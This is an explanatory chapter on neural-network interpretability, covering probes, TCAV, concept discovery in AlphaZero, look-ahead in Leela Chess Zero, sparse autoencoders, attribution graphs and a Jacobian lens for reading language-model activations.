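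Zhou and colleagues agree that readable models are preferable but say they aren't always feasible. In their view, every problem has a minimum complexity for a given level of accuracy, and a model below it will perform badly however well people understand it. Nobody knows this minimum in advance, so it's unclear whether Seaquest needs a complicated policy or Kohler and colleagues missed a simple one. It also matters what people count as readable. On half-cheetah, VIPER's tree kept 96% of the network's score, but it had 9,757 nodes, which hardly anyone would read.

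Rudin seems largely right about loans and bail, though much of the evidence so far comes from her own projects. For images, she offers a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training examples, and says it is about as accurate as an ordinary network. This approach is much less readable than three rules, since a network still calculates the similarities.

Rudin's argument applies only partly to systems that find their own solutions. The theoretical part depends on data being limited, while a game-playing system can generate as many games as needed. There may still be many good policies, but this would be because most individual moves in games like Pong hardly matter, not because data is limited. The practical part applies better. Where a tree or short program performs as well as a network, people can use it instead. Rudin also suggests that organizations selling a complex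 model should at least have to report how accurate a readable one would be.

Nobody has a readable replacement for the language model that writes these programs. This mattered less in the AutoHarness experiment because Gemini finished writing the programs before the games began, so a person could check how one played by reading its Python and ignoring Gemini's weights. When an agent calls a language model for every decision, reading the harness code is not enough to explain its choices, however easy that code is to read.

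## Concepts inside networks, and what AlphaZero taught grandmasters

When a network makes the decisions itself, an explanation of how it decided has to come from its activations. These are unlabeled numbers, so researchers often start with an idea people already have, such as "the king is in check", and look for it in the activations.

### Reading an idea from a layer

The usual tool is a **probe**, a small model that learns to read one idea from one layer of the network. To build a probe for check, someone collects thousands of chess positions, labels each one "check" or "not check", runs the network on all of them, and records the layer's activations $z$. The probe computes

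$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $w \cdot z$ is a weighted sum of the activations, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, until the probe gives a number near 1 for check and near 0 otherwise. For a quantity, such as how many extra pawns a player has, the probe leaves out $\sigma$. The network itself doesn't change.

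If the probe also works on new positions, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the network's output is $3z_1$. If $z_2$ is 1 whenever the king is in check and 0 otherwise, a probe with weights (0, 1) detects check perfectly, but changing $z_2$ would not change the output.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method called TCAV to measure whether the output responds to an idea. For the idea "striped" and a network that recognises zebras, it works like this:

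1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations of one layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector $v$.
3. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate how the "zebra" output $h$ changes if the activations $z(x)$ move a tiny distance along $v$:
$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(z(x) + \epsilon v) - h(z(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(z(x)) \cdot v.$$
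4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which this is positive:
$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

A score of 0.9 means that moving toward "striped" raises the zebra output for 90% of zebra pictures. The score doesn't depend on how much the output rises, so a barely measurable effect counts as much as a large one.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs reliably from 0.5. This test removed a vector for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

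Repetition doesn't help if the concept examples have something else in common. In the two-unit network, moving along (0, 1) leaves the output unchanged, as it should. But if the positions with check also tend to have a high $z_1$, the classifier might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead. Moving along that direction would raise the output at a rate of $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ for every position, so TCAV would give check the maximum score of 1 even though the network doesn't use it.

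Kim and colleagues' own results show how easily this can happen. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector apparently stood partly for business suits, because CEOs wear them in photographs.

They also tested TCAV where they could roughly check the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, so a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then removed the captions, so a network that still recognised cabs must have been using the picture. TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps for the same task correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The comparison slightly favours TCAV, which was given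 "picture" and "caption" as ready-made concepts and produced a number for each.

TCAV helped explain why a network that graded eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. It showed that the network's output for mild disease responded to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give those aneurysms less importance for mild cases.

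### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The networks in those experiments learned from pictures that people had labeled, so it isn't surprising that they contained human ideas. But AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, and a search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined the network without the search.

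The researchers took some concepts from the scoring formula in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that computes things like king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained separate probes on every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested them on 30,000 more. They kept each probe simple by penalizing large weights. They also probed the raw input and a network with random weights, because a concept that a probe could read equally well from those would not be evidence of anything AlphaZero had learned.

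Many human concepts appeared in the network, at least in part. Probes usually detected them poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10 of 20. For the threat of checkmate on the next move, however, accuracy kept rising through the whole network.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's expected result from a few concepts, and tracked how each concept's weight changed during training.

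| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to predict the expected result |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to do so, but only weakly until about 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopted popular human opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settled near those that people use |

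The formula is a surrogate, so its weights show which concepts correlate with AlphaZero's evaluation, not which ones cause it. Some separate evidence is consistent with the weights. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training before he saw the other results. In his view, AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely at 16,000 training steps and soundly by 32,000, and its main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety.

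Imbalance, Stockfish's score for the combination of pieces each side has, is an example of information that a network may contain but not use. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and its weight in the formula was close to zero. The network seems to compute something related to imbalance early on and then drop it.

Even a successful probe may find something slightly different from the human concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of them, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. Stockfish's search handles such captures, so its formula doesn't have to allow for them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does allow for them. Experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero,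 have since tested for look-ahead more directly.

These findings qualify the claim in *The Industrialization of Research* that the computations of such engines don't map onto human concepts. Many do, mostly in the first half of the network, but McGrath and colleagues could explain little of what the later layers compute. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations".

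Alternatively, the concept may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose each player has one bishop left, and a layer has one unit for each bishop, with an activation of 1 if the bishop is on light squares and 0 if it is on dark squares. Chess players care whether the bishops are on opposite colours because such endgames are often drawn. The bishops are on opposite colours at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and on the same colour at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the first pair of points from the second, so a linear probe fails even though the two activations fully determine the answer. A low score therefore shows only that the information isn't available as a weighted sum of the activations.

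An explanation of one trained AlphaZero network may also be wrong about another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. The method and rules were the same each time, so the preference must come from chance events in training, and studying one network alone could not reveal a deeper chess reason for it.

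### Searching for ideas that people lack

Probes and TCAV can only look for ideas that somebody already has. If AlphaZero plays better than people partly because it has ideas they lack, these methods will miss those ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for them directly. Their work first circulated in 2023 and was published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

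"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" calls what machines know $M$ and what humans know $H$. Earlier research mostly studied the overlap, $M \cap H$, while this paper looks for $M - H$, which is what machines know and people don't. A famous candidate is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

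To decide where to look, researchers fed AlphaZero's network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games spread over 8,269 independent directions, and those for the grandmasters' games over 7,857. The raw positions in the two sets were about equally varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the extra directions may not correspond to ideas, or to useful ones.

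The search for concept vectors started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. AlphaZero's search explores many continuations and rejects most of them. The method looks for a vector $v$ on which the chosen line scores at least as high as a rejected one at every step $t$:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

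Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Keeping this sum small favours vectors that use only a few units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so the calculation also needs something to rule it out, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose the gap has to be at least 1, and that at one step the chosen line is higher than the rejected line by 1 on the first unit, equal on the second and lower by 3 on the third. The smallest solution is $(0, 0, -\tfrac{1}{3})$, which means the plan is about keeping the third unit low. If the differences at the next step are 1, 0 and 2, that vector no longer gives a large enough gap, and the smallest solution for both steps is $(1, 0, 0)$. More comparisons leave fewer vectors to choose from, so Schut and colleagues also compared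 the chosen line with rejected lines that split off from it later. They reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something.

This method needs no labeled examples, which is an advantage because earlier research found that different example sets can give inconsistent results. It still assumes that a concept is a straight direction and that a single concept explains the whole plan. It also shares the weakness of a probe, because a vector can separate chosen lines from rejected ones without being the reason AlphaZero chose them. Showing that it was the reason would require intervening on the activations.

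### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or described something familiar. Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each concept's vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities hold. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

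Students that trained on prototypes improved more than students that trained on random positions, both on new prototypes and on random positions. So the prototypes may be good training material in general, and only part of the gain can be credited to a specific concept.

The novelty filter compared how well two sets of directions could rebuild the vector:

$$\min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\|^2.$$

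The $u_i^h$ are directions from the activations for human games, and the $u_i^a$ are directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games. A positive result means that AlphaZero's games account for the vector better than human games do. Concepts passed only if the result was positive for every number of directions $k$ that the researchers tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

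"Novel" here means poorly represented in grandmasters' games. The filter could therefore also pass an idea that players know but rarely use because it is too risky or too hard to calculate over the board.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

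1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle.
2. He or she saw the same puzzles again, with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. He or she tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together, and they gave no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

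| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, which provokes Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, but has the better position because of this weakness. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

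Every player improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the ten concepts that changed would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the smallest value that fits these results is about 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain might still be significant with an error of that size, but by a much smaller margin. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

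It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply expect the answer to be a quiet or strange-looking move and search for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for unobvious ideas and so are less easily primed. They may be right, but a player who solved none of the first 12 puzzles still had some room to adjust. Schut and colleagues compared the student network with a group trained on random positions, but they describe no similar comparison for the grandmasters. One could teach a player some concepts and then test him on both those and others. If he improved equally on both, he would have learned something about AlphaZero's style, or about the puzzles, rather than the particular concepts.

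A grandmaster can also find AlphaZero's move without knowing why AlphaZero plays it. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", which shows that they found them interesting, but not that they had identified what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Schut and colleagues can't fully identify this either. They describe the bishop concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, and warn that this description may not capture it. They also link it to known concepts such as space and recapturing pieces, but much of this could describe many other positions too.

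Still, the players could learn from examples even if nobody had a name for the idea. To test whether they also understood why AlphaZero's plan works, researchers could show them near-copies of a puzzle in which it fails, such as the bishop puzzle with the queen sacrifice available but Black's pawn still on h7. A player who understood the plan would reject the sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

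## Tracing the computation: internal features and circuits

Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero's activations that were associated with its plans, but not the steps the network took to reach those plans. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such steps. They look for the internal features a network uses and for circuits, which are connected sets of features or components that each carry out one part of the computation. They then change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their account predicts.

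### Why single neurons mislead

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label them one by one, as they could if one neuron were active only for chess and another only for cookery. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

Two neurons can represent three ideas. Suppose a text about chess produces the activations (1, 0), a text about cookery (0, 1) and a text about France (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both chess and France, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but the two neurons together can. The arrangement works badly when ideas occur together. A text about chess and cookery would produce (1, 1), which is similar to the pattern for France. This overlap is tolerable only if most ideas are absent from most texts.

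### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

The first step, encoding, turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $z$, which are never negative and mostly zero. The second step, decoding, adds up the directions of the active features to produce $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. A common version trains the weights to minimise

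$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using features. Other versions instead limit how many features can be used, for example by keeping only the 64 strongest of 16,384.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could describe (0.6, 0.8) as France at strength 1, or as chess at 0.6 plus cookery at 0.8. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the penalty favours France. The penalty can also favour a wrong description. For the text about chess and cookery, the exact description of (1, 1) with the lowest penalty is France at 1.25 plus chess at 0.25, although the text doesn't mention France.

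Features have no built-in labels, so researchers, sometimes using language models, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. They can test the resulting label by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that the researchers first took to mean "the sum ends in 5", but that actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on every relevant arithmetic input, which nobody can do for a feature that seems to mean "harmful request".

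### Activation patching

A feature, like a probe, can detect information that the network doesn't use. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

In the earlier network, the output is $3z_1$, and $z_2$ is 1 when the king is in check. Suppose position A, with check, produces activations $(z_1, z_2) = (2, 1)$ and an output of 6, while position B, without check, produces (1, 0) and an output of 3. Copying $z_2$ from A into B gives (1, 1), and the output is still 3. Copying $z_1$ instead gives (2, 0) and changes the output to 6, so the output depends on $z_1$ and not on $z_2$.

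If inputs A and B differ in twenty ways, a copied state may carry several of those differences, and the experiment won't show which one changed the answer.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A network like AlphaZero's plays chess well even without its search program. It might rely on a large collection of rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's network had learned to look ahead. The network they studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

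Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, the information it stores at h4 should affect its choice of move before the knight has moved.

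For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They selected changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that simple rules of thumb would tend to miss the difference. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

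They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives to the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

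Jenner and colleagues next looked for the route this information takes. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between squares, and each head has a table of 4,096 numbers that sets how much passes from every square to every other. They took one head in layer 12 and set to zero only the number that connects the third move's landing square to the first move's. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

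Another experiment makes it less likely that Leela simply recognises h4 as a good square for a rook without working out what happens there. Leela has heads whose connections resemble the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's landing square, but only in heads matching the piece that would move there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces did little. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece will do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

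A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They follow only one line of play, so they don't show that Leela searches, which would mean comparing alternatives. The puzzles are also unusual, because in 83% of them the first two moves land on the same square, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects are generally weaker, and the single number in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the exact algorithm.

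### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Even a correct account of look-ahead wouldn't always predict Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move Leela would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of the layers that followed. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 that it "forgot" in this way.

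Leela still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The same interventions had similar, somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe play.

To test whether this caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before, so caution is sometimes right. The researchers can't say exactly how the network implements this preference. Still, their result shows that someone who found only the look-ahead circuit would wrongly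 expect the winning sacrifice thousands of times.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that learned the game and found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. That is much further ahead than the two turns tested in Leela, although most steps in Sokoban are just walking.

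This network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step of the game to the next. Its plan gets longer and better during the first few steps of a level. At the start, the network sometimes walks in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this pacing gives the network extra computation before it commits to a push, and that training encourages it. Someone explaining the network from its moves alone would probably miss this and might take the pacing for confusion.

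### Attribution graphs

In Leela, researchers knew which squares to examine. A language model offers no such guide, so Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how internal features produce one word of output. (The attribution graphs described earlier connect words in the text.)

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and usually a second part, which processes each word's activations separately. The researchers trained a **transcoder** to imitate the second part using features that are mostly inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts the output that the second part would compute from them. Substituting the transcoder for the original components produces a **replacement model**.

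In a test with an 18-layer language model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test left out easy cases by using only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches exactly, but this says nothing about whether the features are right, because the correction guarantees the match. The graph then gives each connection the value

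$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. The total arriving at a feature determines whether it becomes active.

One prompt contains the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, "(N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing that word's first letter, and these lead to the output "DAG".

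The corrections appear in the graph as **error nodes**, which influence features but have no explanation. If a feature receives 1 unit of input from other features and 3 from error nodes, the graph explains only a quarter of its input. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the capitalization and spelling of the request. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal.

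Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the model correctly answered B, for 1945. The graph showed that the model wrote "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it had picked that option.

The researchers checked their graphs by strengthening or weakening features. The effects were usually in the expected direction, but the tests were coarse because they typically changed several features at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect. More detailed predictions were reasonably accurate for a few layers after a change and much less accurate in later layers. The graphs also take a lot of work to read, since even a trimmed one can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The software library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) lets other people make such graphs, and its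 developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Do the features belong to the network?

If a network really uses a feature, two autoencoders trained on that network should both find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Those trained on part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%.

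Many of the unmatched features had convincing labels. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the first autoencoder would have no reason to doubt the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

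Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend autoencoders. They trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features appeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different network and a looser rule for matching features. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

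As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Two autoencoders may describe the same region with different directions, just as any location on a map can be described using north and east or northeast and northwest, and neither set has to be wrong. Researchers could therefore trust a feature more if it recurs across runs, or describe the region instead of its individual directions.

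A feature that recurs across runs may still not be real, since all the runs could share a bias. A stricter test uses artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Earlier research cited by Gerasimov and colleagues found plausible labels for features from networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned.

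### Several circuits, one behaviour

Even with the right features, more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a network detects check twice, so that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1 when the king is in check and 0 otherwise, and the output is

$$\max(z_1, z_2).$$

Three researchers can observe the network correctly and still reach different conclusions. One deletes $z_2$, sees that the output is still right for every position, and reports that $z_1$ is the circuit. Another deletes $z_1$ and reports that $z_2$ is. A third deletes each unit in turn, finds that neither deletion makes the output wrong, and concludes that the network detects check somewhere else.

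Deleting both units at once would answer the question here, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. Leela's 360 attention heads form 64,620 pairs and about 7.7 million groups of three. So even when a small circuit reproduces a behaviour, the network may also rely on other components. The replacement model is a surrogate, so it too could match the original's outputs while working differently, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

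### What mechanistic interpretability is for

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting requests for harmful information, including requests that use jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

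An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations was also significantly worse on the new requests, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained some of the information needed to recognise harm.

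Smith and colleagues decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority, but not to abandon it. They doubt that autoencoders will transform the field, and they aren't sure that a model has a "true" set of concepts to find. They favour the more pragmatic aim of understanding a model well enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception, even if the account is incomplete.

One objection is that the comparison favoured probes, because someone had already decided what to look for and labelled thousands of examples. An autoencoder should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues' own experience gives this some support, because autoencoder features helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could reveal similar problems,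 and that adding autoencoders to standard probes did not consistently improve results.

The pragmatic aim seems sensible, but it doesn't replace the original one. The linear probe that performed best in the comparison can flag a harmful request without showing how the model recognises harm or what it does next, so a method can pass a practical test and explain very little. A method that fails such a test could still be right about a circuit, as Jenner and colleagues' work on Leela probably is, but it needs stronger evidence when simpler methods keep outperforming it.

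Another response is to change the network instead of the tool. Training can force most of a network's weights to be zero, so each unit has only a few connections and a person can follow them directly. This resembles Rudin's advice to build readable models from the start, and it has a similar drawback, since the restriction may make the network less capable. A clear circuit in the new network also doesn't explain how an existing network works.

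### Words a model is ready to say

A method from July 2026 reads activations without training an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, work out which words a language model's internal state makes it more likely to write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

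which is the average effect of a small change in activations at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of slopes.

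In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing $3^2 - 2$ internally. Partway through the copied sentence, the top words from the lens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. None of these words appeared in the output.

The researchers then asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model wrote "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's top five choices 88% of the time.

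The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so this result is less surprising than it looks. In a more informative experiment, the researchers found the model's general representation of each concept by another method and split it into two parts. One part, a combination of 16 lens directions, contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder succeeded 5% of the time, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

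Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a theory of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also report that when these representations are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but has trouble with more complex reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee and colleagues' paper changed partly in response to their questions.

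The lens only approximates what the model could put into words. It works best for concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. It also doesn't show much of the model's computation. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, the model used the past tense correctly, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. If they instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage. The model had used the tense both times, so failing to find an idea in the lens doesn't show that the model isn't using it.

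## When a model explains itself

Language models can also describe their own reasoning in plain English, which takes far less work than drawing an attribution graph. These descriptions come in three easily confused forms. A **chain of thought** is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A **justification** is a reason it gives afterwards, when asked. A **self-report** is a statement about the model's own internal state, ideally one that developers have trained it to make accurately.

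Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68", followed by the total, 408. The model can read its own earlier text, so it can add the 340 and 68 it has already written. If someone changes the 68 to 78 before the model writes the total, and it then writes 418, the text was part of the computation.

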